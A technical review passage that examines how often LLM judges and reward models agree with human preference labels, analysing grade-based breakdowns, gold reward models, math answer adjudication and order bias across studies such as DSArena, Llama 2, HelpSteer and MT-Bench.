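Newer judges do not necessarily agree with people more. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had submitted their own data and compared two AI agents' complete analyses. They then gave 500 of these comparisons to three recent judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with 67.2% of the human votes, MiMo V2.6 Pro with 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna with 66.2%. These rates correspond to a kappa of only about 0.32 to 0.34.

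DSArena voters could not call a tie, which makes these figures look worse next to the 85% on MT-Bench. On the opening MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 or the human rater called a tie in 36% of comparisons. If both had been forced to pick a winner in those comparisons and had agreed half the time, GPT-4's overall agreement would have been about 72%. The missing tie option could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it.

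Some of the models on DSArena were far apart, so closeness between models is only part of the explanation. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 433 of its 551. A rule could pick Claude Opus 5 whenever it appears, pick GPT-5.6 Sol otherwise, and toss a coin if neither is present. It would match about 65% of all the votes without reading any reports. The rule has the advantage of using the models' names and past results, but its agreement rate is within about two percentage points of the rate for judges that read the full analyses.

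Sun and colleagues do not break agreement down by the gap between models, and they collected only one human vote per comparison, so agreement between humans can't be measured. They found that the judges and the voters consistently favored different qualities. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges did so 57% of the time on average. The judges more often chose the analysis that made more use of software tools, and their explanations put more weight on validation and statistical support.

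In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while people chose it in 41%. But the judges also decided which report was more correct, and some voters may have disagreed with them about that.

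## Agreement when annotators grade how much better a response is

Annotators sometimes grade how much better one response is, or how sure they are of their choice. These grades measure the gap between individual responses instead of between models. AI judges match people's choices far more often on pairs with high grades than on pairs with low ones, where they do little better than chance. But the grade usually comes from the same person whose choice the judge has to match, and that alone can make agreement fall steeply as grades drop.

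### Scales for confidence and scales for size

Some scales record confidence. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to compare two summaries of a Reddit post and mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. A score of 1 means the labeler was most confident in one summary, 9 means the labeler was most confident in the other, and scores near 5 mean the labeler was unsure.

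Other scales record the size of the difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which the researchers coded from −3 to 3. They left out zero to discourage neutral ratings. Annotators could decline to choose only by marking both responses as invalid.

An annotator's confidence in a preference is different from the size of the quality difference they see. They can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect that one is much better without being able to check its facts. Some scales combine the two, using the lowest grade both for tiny differences and for cases where the annotator is unsure.

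### Reward models on the Llama 2 data

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports the best-known agreement figures for each grade. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, chose one, and graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained two reward models on these labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested them as judges on 1,000 comparisons held out from each weekly batch.

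| Test pairs | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

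On the pairs each model was trained for, agreement fell from 81% for one model and 94% for the other to about 55% for both, close to the 50% expected by chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute the fall to annotators' subjectivity and the fine details that separate similar responses. They say humans also agree with each other more on the more distinct pairs, but they give no figures, so we can't tell from the table how much of the fall comes from the judges.

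Close pairs barely separate a good judge from a poor one. Both reward models were compared with the same human labels, so any difference in their agreement must come from the models. On the helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model's agreement was higher by 16 points at the highest grade, 10 at the next, 7 at "slightly better" and 2.5 at the lowest. The probability model predicts this pattern, since a judge's errors reduce agreement less on close pairs.

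Two choices by the researchers may have made the fall steeper. They trained the reward models on the grades as well as the choices, by adding a margin m to the usual training formula:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − m)

Here σ turns a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and m is larger for higher grades. For pairs with high grades, the loss therefore stays high until the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Touvron and colleagues found that adding this margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on the more distinct pairs. They also excluded from the safety data every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. This removed some choices that a safety judge would probably have contradicted, many of which may have been on pairs with high grades.

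GPT-4, prompted to choose the best answer, did worse overall. It matched 58.6% of the helpfulness choices and 58.1% of the safety choices, with no breakdown by grade. These figures are far below its 85% on MT-Bench, but the Llama 2 annotators, like the DSArena voters, could not choose a tie, and the two responses in each pair came from variants of one model.

### A prompted judge on graded summaries

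Few studies have broken down a prompted judge's agreement with humans by the human grade. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in a preliminary experiment on the OpenAI summaries, reported in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. They drew 500 pairs at each of four confidence scores (2, 4, 6 and 8) and asked Llama-3.3-70B, which had no special training for the task, to pick the better summary. Both Llama and a smaller reward model trained on AI labels agreed with the human label less often when the labeler was less confident.

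The researchers also measured the reward margins of a much larger reward model, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, on pairs at the same four scores. The margins tended to rise with human confidence. Judges therefore give small margins to many of the pairs that people find close, although the correlation doesn't show whether people agree with one another about those pairs.

The result is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues treat a higher score as greater certainty all the way from 1 to 9. The scale that Stiennon and colleagues describe runs from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Scores of 2 and 8 indicate equal confidence, and 4 and 6 equal doubt, so agreement should be high at both ends and low in the middle. Lin and colleagues may have converted the scores first, but their account of the method doesn't mention it. If they used the original scores, agreement could rise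 with the score because the judge favored the second summary, not because annotators were more confident. That wouldn't explain the rising reward margins, though, since a reward model scores each summary separately.

The experiment has no figures for how often humans agreed with one another at each score. The nearest substitute comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who compared their own judgments on different kinds of pairs. They agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where a single model had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a weaker model had written one summary and a person the other. If all the pairs of each kind were equally close, a perfect judge would match one researcher 77% of the time on the hard pairs and 89% on the easy ones. A fall of about 12 points from easy to hard pairs would therefore not be evidence against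 a judge.

When the researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may be due to politeness or persuasion, but it suggests that many of the original disagreements arose because one reader had missed a detail, rather than from firm differences in taste. An AI judge that noticed such a detail would still be marked wrong whenever the labeler had missed it.

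### Removing unsure pairs raises agreement

Researchers often drop the pairs that people found hard. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each labeler so that labels above it would match the researchers' own choices 80% of the time. They used only those labels to decide which reward model was best. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time.

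This filter raises a judge's score without any change in the judge. If labelers and researchers were equally reliable and all pairs equally close, a perfect judge would match 84% of labels when humans agree with each other 73% of the time, and 89% when they agree 80% of the time.

A judge can look better than people if it is scored only on pairs where annotators were confident, while the human score also includes less confident choices. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 Large only on summary pairs with confidence scores of 1, 2, 8 or 9, which mark the most confident choices. With the best prompt, it matched 78% of the human labels. They compared this with the 73% to 77% human-human agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had reported and concluded that the judge performed well in absolute terms. But the human figures include many less confident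 choices. On confident pairs alone, human-human agreement is probably nearer 80%, which would put the judge level with people or slightly behind.

The filtered pairs are better for comparing judges. On the same confident labels, the small version of PaLM 2 agreed with people 73.8% of the time and the extra-small version 62.7%. The extra-small model disagreed with people on more than a third of the pairs they found easiest, and most of those disagreements must be the model's errors.

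Filtering individual annotations has an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations for most pairs, kept the three most similar and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining annotations spanned more than two points, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw annotations to 0.843 after they dropped the first group and 0.878 after they dropped the second.

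Much of that rise would occur even if annotators had no real preference. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better". At least three of them will choose the same option, so the three most similar annotations, which the filter keeps, are always unanimous. With four people this happens 62.5% of the time, and with three people 25%.

This kappa is also weighted by the square of the distance between two ratings on the scale, so it measures how far apart the ratings are rather than whether annotators agree on the winner. Two annotators who pick opposite winners, each by a slight margin, are penalized no more than two who pick the same winner but call it "slightly better" and "much better". Weighted agreement can therefore be high even when annotators often disagree about which response won, particularly on close pairs.

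Low-confidence labels do contain some information, since Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models were more accurate when the training data included them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each from the same collection. The model trained only on the pairs with the lowest human-human agreement was clearly the least accurate. When compared at the same stage of training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.18 with expert ratings of a summary's relevance, against 0.69 for the model trained on a range of agreement levels. But its correlation with ratings of factual consistency was 0.41, higher than the other model's 0.22, so people's choices on disputed pairs evidently lean one way often enough for a model to learn something from them.

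Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement largely follows the gap in quality between two responses. Their example of a disputed pair fits this well, since the two summaries of a post about a road trip express nearly the same question, and 22 annotators split 11 to 11 over them. A pair from the same collection that doesn't fit is two summaries of a post about wedding anxieties, over which seven labelers split four to three. One summary was accurate but missed the main point, while the other covered more of the post but got a detail wrong. Stiennon and colleagues chose that example to show how people trade accuracy against coverage. Dropping pairs with low agreement removes both pairs that are nearly the same and pairs that involve this kind of trade-off.

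### How well a grade measures the gap

Slight preferences are the easiest to sway. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the final labels favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from "slightly better" labels, which went to the second response in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%. The second response won 56% of the slight preferences but only about 52% of the stronger ones.

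The researchers suggest that annotators may have favored the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written the second response more often. The separate helpfulness scores also favored the second response, which fits either explanation. But a real difference in quality would probably have shown up more in the stronger grades, where annotators favored the two positions almost equally. Order bias therefore seems more likely. If so, a judge that ignored the order would lose agreement with annotators mainly on the close pairs.

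The separate scores appear to confirm that the grades measure quality. They had a 0.90 correlation with the preference labels, and in 93.4% of the strong preferences, the two responses differed by three or four points in helpfulness. But the same annotators had scored the two responses just before comparing them, so the match may partly reflect their consistency within one sitting. Direct comparison also picked up finer differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the final label favored one 45.5% of the time.

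The same words can also mean different things in different datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reused the scale for more than 40,000 pairs. Labels for general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" in each direction, with fewer near zero, while those for prompts in languages other than English clustered around zero.

Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first group and Translated supplied those for the second. The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but they also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses more alike. The first explanation is incomplete at best, since Scale AI also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the labels clustered around zero. Whatever the cause, "better" may mean a larger gap in quality in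 one part of the dataset than in another. The same problem appears in the Llama 2 figures, where the helpfulness model matched 90% of "significantly better" choices on safety pairs but only 81% on the helpfulness pairs it was built for.

A more direct test is whether a high grade from some annotators predicts that others will choose the same response. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked the labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* against the answers of annotators who had not contributed to those labels. Agreement was only 3.65 points higher for strong labels than for weak ones. The dataset's filters had already removed the pairs that divided people most, which may have narrowed the difference. Still, the result suggests that the grades poorly predict whether another person will agree.

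When the researchers reused the annotations that had formed each label, agreement was 100% at every grade except a tie, because the filtering rules guarantee it. Three annotations that span at most two points can disagree about which response is better only if all three say "slightly better", and their average then rounds to zero, which is a tie. Every other label comes from three people who chose the same response, so their agreement with it doesn't indicate how close the pair was.

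Even accurate grades would not map neatly onto agreement, because some prompts divide people more than others. Khorasani and colleagues allow for this by dividing the gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a noise level s that depends on the prompt:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

Votes alone can't distinguish a small gap in quality from a noisy prompt. A gap of 2 on a prompt with a noise level of 4 gives the better response 62% of the votes, and so does a gap of 0.5 with a noise level of 1. Grades could in principle help, since they are supposed to record the gap itself. But the researchers prove that a single comparison isn't enough to recover a prompt's noise level even if the margins are known exactly, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses.

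### When one person supplies both the grade and the answer

In the Llama 2 tests, the same annotator made the choice that the judge had to match and gave the grade used to group the pair. This is also true of most of the OpenAI summary comparisons, since each was usually handled by one labeler. As a result, agreement can be lower for pairs with lower grades even when all the pairs are equally close in quality.

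Suppose an annotator's impression of a pair is the true quality gap plus a random error that follows a normal distribution. The annotator picks whichever response seems better and grades the pair by how large the difference seems. Now let the true gap be the same for every pair, at half the standard deviation of the errors. People then pick the better response 69% of the time, so a perfect judge agrees with them 69% of the time overall. Sorting the pairs by grade gives a very different impression:

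| Difference the annotator perceives, in standard deviations | Perfect judge agrees with the annotator | Second person agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |

The judge's agreement rises by 32 points even though all the pairs are equally close and the judge never makes a mistake. An annotator has to make a large error to strongly prefer the worse response, and large errors are rare, so most of the annotators' mistakes get low grades. The helpfulness model's rise on the Llama 2 data, from 55% to 81%, is smaller than the rise here. Real pairs do differ in closeness, but part of the fall in agreement at low grades comes from annotators' mistakes, so the fall overstates the effect of closeness.

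Researchers can fix this by taking the grade from one person and the answer from another. In the example above, a perfect judge would match the second person 69% of the time whatever grade the first had given, so if agreement still varied with the grade in real data, that would reflect differences between the pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has at least three annotators for each pair and is large enough to test AI judges this way, provided that researchers use the annotations from before the outliers were removed.

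## Agreement when a reward model or a correct answer fixes the gap

A person's label depends on taste and attention as well as on the two responses. Some researchers therefore replace the person with a gold reward model, which they treat as the true standard, or use questions that have a correct answer. Correct answers remove human disagreement from the comparison, but a gold reward model only hides it, and its choice on the closest pairs can be arbitrary.

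### How a gold reward model sorts the pairs

The gold model scores both responses to each prompt, and the higher-scoring one counts as better. Researchers then group the pairs by reward margin and calculate how often the judge picks the higher-scoring response in each group.

A reward model can score tens of thousands of pairs at low cost, and it normally gives the same text the same score every time. The margins between its scores also tend to rise with people's confidence in their choices, so they aren't arbitrary.

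Grouping pairs by gap shows differences between judges that an overall agreement rate does not. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all matched people's choices 60% of the time but made their errors at different gaps. The judges that erred mostly on pairs with wide gaps ranked the items much less accurately than the other judges did.

In the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses' reward scores differ by a margin of m, a judge is e^m times as likely to prefer the higher-scoring response as the lower-scoring one. That ratio is about 1.1 at a margin of 0.1 and about 20 at a margin of 3. Preferring the lower-scoring response is therefore hardly any evidence of a bad judge at a margin of 0.1, but strong evidence at a margin of 3.

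All this assumes that the gold model has picked the right response. At small margins, retraining the model can change which response it scores higher. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human labels in different random orders. In one test pair, both replies to a request for help with a running routine just asked what kind the user wanted. The ten margins averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If such margins follow a normal distribution, an eleventh model would be almost equally likely to score either reply higher. In another pair, one response refused a request for a singer's home address and the other gave an address. The average margin was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so practically any model trained this way would score the refusal higher.

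A gold model also has the same problem as an annotator who supplies both the grade and the answer. Its margin and its preferred response come from the same two scores, so its mistakes fall mostly in the small-margin groups and make the judge look less accurate there. Researchers could avoid this by taking the margin from one reward model and the preferred response from another trained on different data.

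A reward model can be wrong even when the margin is large. In an example from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model to be trained on these labels favored the correct answer. They then compared a selection method that prioritized pairs on which the two models strongly contradicted each other with one that avoided such pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model noticeably less often on the first set. A second model's preference can therefore expose errors that the margin alone doesn't.

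Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a different gold model. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used a gold reward model to compare language models trained on AI feedback with ones trained on human feedback, and found that AI feedback could give better results. The finding held with two other gold models. This check can reveal a bias specific to one reward model, but not a bias that all of them share, such as a preference for longer responses.

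### Prompted judges at small and large margins

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests GPT-5 as a prompted judge against a stored quality score between 0 and 1 for each response, which works like a gold reward model's score. GPT-5 first rated the responses one at a time. It then directly compared the two responses in each of 3,662 pairs that it had rated equally but whose stored scores differed. Its accuracy was 78.5% overall, rising from 66.3% on the pairs with the smallest gaps in stored score to 94.1% on those with the largest.

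The figure for small gaps is much harder to interpret. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* takes the stored scores as given and describes them as proxies for true quality, so they may sometimes favor the worse response. If the stored scores and GPT-5 make independent errors, several combinations would produce the same result:

| Share of pairs on which the stored scores favor the better response | GPT-5's true accuracy if it matches the scores 66.3% of the time |
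|---|---|
| 100% | 66% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 75% | 83% |
| 66.3% | 100% |

The 94.1% agreement between GPT-5 and the stored scores on large-gap pairs leaves far less room for error. Unless the two share errors, GPT-5 must be right on at least 94.1% of these pairs.

The same dataset shows how much the choice of pairs affects a judge's overall score. Each prompt came with four ordinary responses and one that a model had written to be bad. GPT-5 scored each response separately. Excluding ties, it agreed with the stored scores on 67.6% of pairs of ordinary responses, 98.2% of pairs that included the bad response, and 88.2% of all pairs. Pairs that included the bad response were only four of the ten possible pairs per prompt, but they made up about two thirds of the pairs counted because GPT-5 had tied most of the ordinary pairs.

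Some benchmarks include only pairs that are close in quality. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, leaves out pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. AI judges produced the scores, and people then checked the labels. Three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time, then about 85% after discussing them. As with the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues compared, discussion may have uncovered details that some annotators had missed. A low score on this benchmark could therefore reflect real mistakes by the reward model, but the annotators' remaining disagreement makes it hard to tell how many.

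### When reward models contradict the human label

Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models to look for mistakes in the human labels of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. They called this average the preference strength.

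Unlike an ordinary reward margin, preference strength can be negative. A value near zero indicates that the models score the two responses about equally. A strongly negative value indicates that they score the response the person rejected much higher, so the pairs with the lowest strength are not near-ties.

The researchers then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and compared its choices with the human labels in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 matched 95.6% of the labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. It presumably sided with the reward models on most of the other 83.6% of that last group, so it agreed with them often at both extremes, where their margins were large, and matched the human labels only slightly more than half the time in the middle.

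Next, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two parts scored about 50%. They concluded that the lowest fifth of the labels were incorrect and the next fifth ambiguous. When they reversed the labels in the lowest fifth and trained again, accuracy improved.

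"Incorrect" is probably too strong a word for many of these labels. The researchers cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's staff and its crowd workers. At that rate, if all the pairs were equally close and everyone equally reliable, about 25% of labels would have gone to the response most people liked less. If the pairs were instead a mixture of true ties and unanimous choices, a perfect judge would disagree with 37% of the labels. The ten models contradicted about 25% of the labels in the training data. Ordinary disagreement between people could account for all of those contradictions, although the models may not have sided with the majority each time.

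An unusual label may be a mistake, or it may accurately record what one person preferred. Such differences in preference are more likely in HH-RLHF because it combines two aims, helpfulness and avoiding harm. People who prioritize different aims can reasonably make opposite choices about a cautious response.

Whether reversing the labels helped also depends on who labeled the validation data. Reward models trained on the original labels did better on the original human validation labels. The models trained on corrected labels gave steadier results across three validation sets, but GPT-4 had labeled one of those sets and helped select the pairs in another. Wang and colleagues interpret the first result as overfitting to noise. It could also mean that the corrections removed some real human preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share.

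Correcting labels this way may help train a reward model to predict typical preferences, but it would spoil a test of whether AI judges agree with people. In the lowest group of 500, reversing every label would raise GPT-4's agreement from 16% to as much as 84% without changing any of its verdicts.

### Assuming that close labels are noisier

Researchers who simulate human labels, or train models on real ones, often assume that people make more errors on close pairs. The Bradley-Terry model has this assumption built in. Its flip rate, the share of labels that favor the lower-scoring response, falls from 48% when the two scores differ by 0.1 to 5% when they differ by 3. A simpler model uses the same flip rate for every pair. If that rate were 20%, a judge that always picked the higher-scoring response would agree with 80% of labels, however close the pair.

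Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, extend the idea to labels for which of two preferences is stronger. If a labeler prefers A to B and C to D, the researchers ask whether A's margin over B is larger than C's margin over D, and train a model on the answers. In training, they put the difference between the two margins into the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats an answer as less certain when the margins are similar.

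This noise pattern is an assumption of the Bradley-Terry formula, not a measurement of how often people make mistakes. In the main experiments, the margins came from scores that language models had given to responses, so the researchers call them "proxy margins". When a simulation generates labels from this formula, agreement falls at small margins only because the formula assumes it does. The rate of the fall also depends on the scale of the reward scores. Doubling every score would reduce the flip rate of a pair with a margin of 1 from 27% to 12%, although the responses would be the same.

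In the experiments, one version of the method gave every preference equal weight, while another used strong preferences more often. The first was better at predicting which response had the higher score, but the second wrote better responses. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that getting better at weak preferences can mean getting worse at strong ones. These results are some evidence that a model that is more accurate on near-ties is not necessarily more useful for training.

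### Math answers where one is right and one is wrong

When a question has a known answer, there is no doubt about which verdict is right. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, had eight open models answer problems from the math datasets GSM8K (grade-school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice problems) and MATH (competition problems). The models then judged pairs of answers, with the reasoning included, in both orders. For each pair, a judge decided whether both answers were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. Random guessing among the four would be right 25% of the time.

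The most informative pairs have exactly one correct answer. Some judges were fairly good at recognizing it, while the smallest did no better than guessing:

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52% | 44% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 24% | 23% |

For every pair of models, the researchers compared the judge's accuracy with the ability gap, which is the dataset score of the model that answered correctly minus the score of the model that answered incorrectly, so it is negative when the weaker model was right. Accuracy rose with this gap, and a straight line accounts for more than 78% of the variation (r² > 0.78). The best judge's accuracy sometimes approached 100% when a much stronger model had the correct answer, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model had it.

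Human disagreement can't explain these failures. When an answer is certainly correct, p is 1 in the formula for splitting the shortfall, so the whole shortfall is due to the judge. Every pair also has the same gap in correctness, since one answer is right and the other wrong. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to be rare in math and code when the models differ clearly in skill, but a pair can still be difficult for a judge that can't tell which solution is valid.

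Accuracy below 20% is worse than guessing, which suggests that something drew the judges toward the wrong verdict. They may not have chosen the stronger model's answer every time they erred, since they could also call both answers correct or both wrong. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favor stronger models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. This preference often leads to the correct verdict, since the stronger model is right more often, but it fails on questions where the weaker model is right.

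To test whether style matters, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. The classifiers were right 70% to 75% of the time. This supports the style explanation but doesn't prove it, because word choice and grammar can also reflect how hard a problem is. And if one verdict is very common, a classifier can score well by always predicting it.

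Some of the errors may have a simpler explanation. A question that a strong model gets wrong and a weak model gets right is likely to contain a trap. A judge that falls into the same trap would endorse the strong model's answer even if both solutions were written in the same style. Having one model rewrite all the solutions without changing their reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

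The errors did little harm to model rankings. The large judges consistently identified the better model in a pair, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so more than 90% of the time. Picking individual answers was harder. When Llama 3.1 70B chose between two models' answers, its choices scored on average only 0.3 percentage points higher than the better model alone, and Qwen 2.5 14B's choices scored 0.9 points higher. On average, it worked at least as well to have the judge solve the problem itself and then take a majority vote of the three answers.

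These judges date from 2024, so their accuracy is a poor guide to current models, but more recent judges still make errors against a fixed standard. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges' assessments of AI agents' tool use with the results of a program that checks it. For one small model's work, GPT-5's agreement with the program fell from 87.3% on easy tasks to 73.3% on hard ones. When GPT-5 could see the reference answer, agreement still fell, from 86.0% to 76.9%.

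Those groups reflect task difficulty, not the gap between two responses, so the figures can't be compared directly with accuracy by reward margin. They do show that agreement can fall without any human disagreement or narrowing of the quality gap. When the judge had no reference answer, part of the fall may come from the scoring rules, which gave full marks by default. If agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, a judge that relies on the default will be wrong more often on those tasks. But the default can't fully explain the fall, since agreement also fell when the judge had the answer.

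## What happens when the same pair is judged twice

Researchers can also show a judge the same pair twice, either in the same order or with the order reversed, and record whether it picks the same winner. This test uses no human votes, so human disagreement can't explain a change in the verdict. If one response is better, a judge that picks each of them once must have been wrong once. The test works even on questions with no correct answer, but a judge can pass it and still be wrong every time.

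### Identical repeats and swapped orders

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures each kind of repetition separately. Repetition stability is the share of identical runs that produce the judge's most common answer, averaged over all pairs. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response has perfect repetition stability and a position consistency of zero. Tossing a coin gives a position consistency of 50%, but a repetition stability of 75% over three runs, because at least two of any three tosses match.

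*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates a judge's preference for a response from its lean toward a position. Verdicts run from +2 (the response in position A is much better) to −2 (the response in position B is much better). If v₁ is the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then

preference = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

lean = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

Suppose a judge first rates the response in position A slightly better (+1). After the swap, it rates the other response, now in position A, much better (+2). Its lean toward position A is 1.5, and its preference for the original winner is −0.5, so it prefers the response that lost the first comparison.

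A steady lean mostly affects near-ties, because the winner changes whenever the lean is larger than the preference. The calculation assumes evenly spaced grades and is less accurate near the ends of the scale.

### Order bias and the quality gap

Zheng and colleagues tested this on very close pairs by having GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening MT-Bench questions twice. Three judges then compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases, favored the first answer in 30% and favored the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude in 24%. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude's consistency rose to 56% and it tended to favor the second answer instead, so much of its apparent order bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

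GPT-4 was more consistent when the answers came from different models. It gave the same verdict in both orders in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude, 73.8% between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Each figure is based on about 80 comparisons, so only the 98.8% clearly differs from the 65% for two answers by the same model.

Shi and colleagues studied the link on a much larger scale, with 15 judges, about 40 models and more than 150,000 judgments. They compared each model's responses with a fixed baseline, which was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on a set of software development tasks. Position consistency rose with the quality gap for every judge. They measured the gap as follows:

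overall win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs

quality gap = |overall win rate − ½|

A model with 60 consistent wins, 20 consistent losses and 20 inconsistent pairs has an overall win rate of 70% and a gap of 0.2.

Some of the reported relationship between the gap and position consistency is arithmetic, because both are calculated from the same verdicts. The formula for the gap simplifies to half the difference between the shares of consistent wins and consistent losses, so the gap can never exceed half the position consistency. A gap of 0.4 therefore requires a consistency of at least 80%, whatever the responses are like. A judge that always picks the first response would produce a gap of zero for every model, regardless of quality.

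Long texts barely worsen order bias. When Shi and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts this bias, the lengths of the question, the response and the whole prompt added almost nothing. The difference in length between two responses may still affect which one a judge prefers.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided the circular measure by controlling which models wrote the responses. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. The easier set used six models of very different strength, and the harder set used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores from a reward model varied less in the harder set, and 20 researchers who compared a sample of the answers took 10.4 minutes per pair there, against 7.3 in the easier set. The AI judges were about three times as inconsistent on the harder set. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed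 to keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. This is better evidence that order bias grows as the quality gap narrows, because the pairs were not sorted by the judges' own verdicts.

Difficult questions can also make judges less consistent. Norman and colleagues found that after the two responses were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test whose labels reflect objective correctness. The rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

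### Random changes and steady leans

A judge may change its verdict because its output is partly random or because it favors the response shown in one position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran 29 deliberately close pairs through two small OpenAI models 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median rates for the two models were only 4% and 6%, but 28% of pairs had rates above 20%. At a rate of 20%, two runs on the same pair contradict each other 32% of the time.

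The order of the responses varied between runs, so these figures can include order bias as well as randomness. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output, cut the average rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in 21 of the 29 pairs. But the paper uses the label "A" both for the response shown first and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so GPT-4o-mini could instead have been favoring its own writing.

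Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured the two causes separately. Four models summarized 200 science articles from The Guardian at nearly equal lengths, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders without a "tie" option. Depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt, swapping the order changed the winner on 24% to 53% of pairs. For 50 of the articles, the researchers also repeated identical prompts:

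| Judge | Verdict changes on an identical repeat | Winner changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

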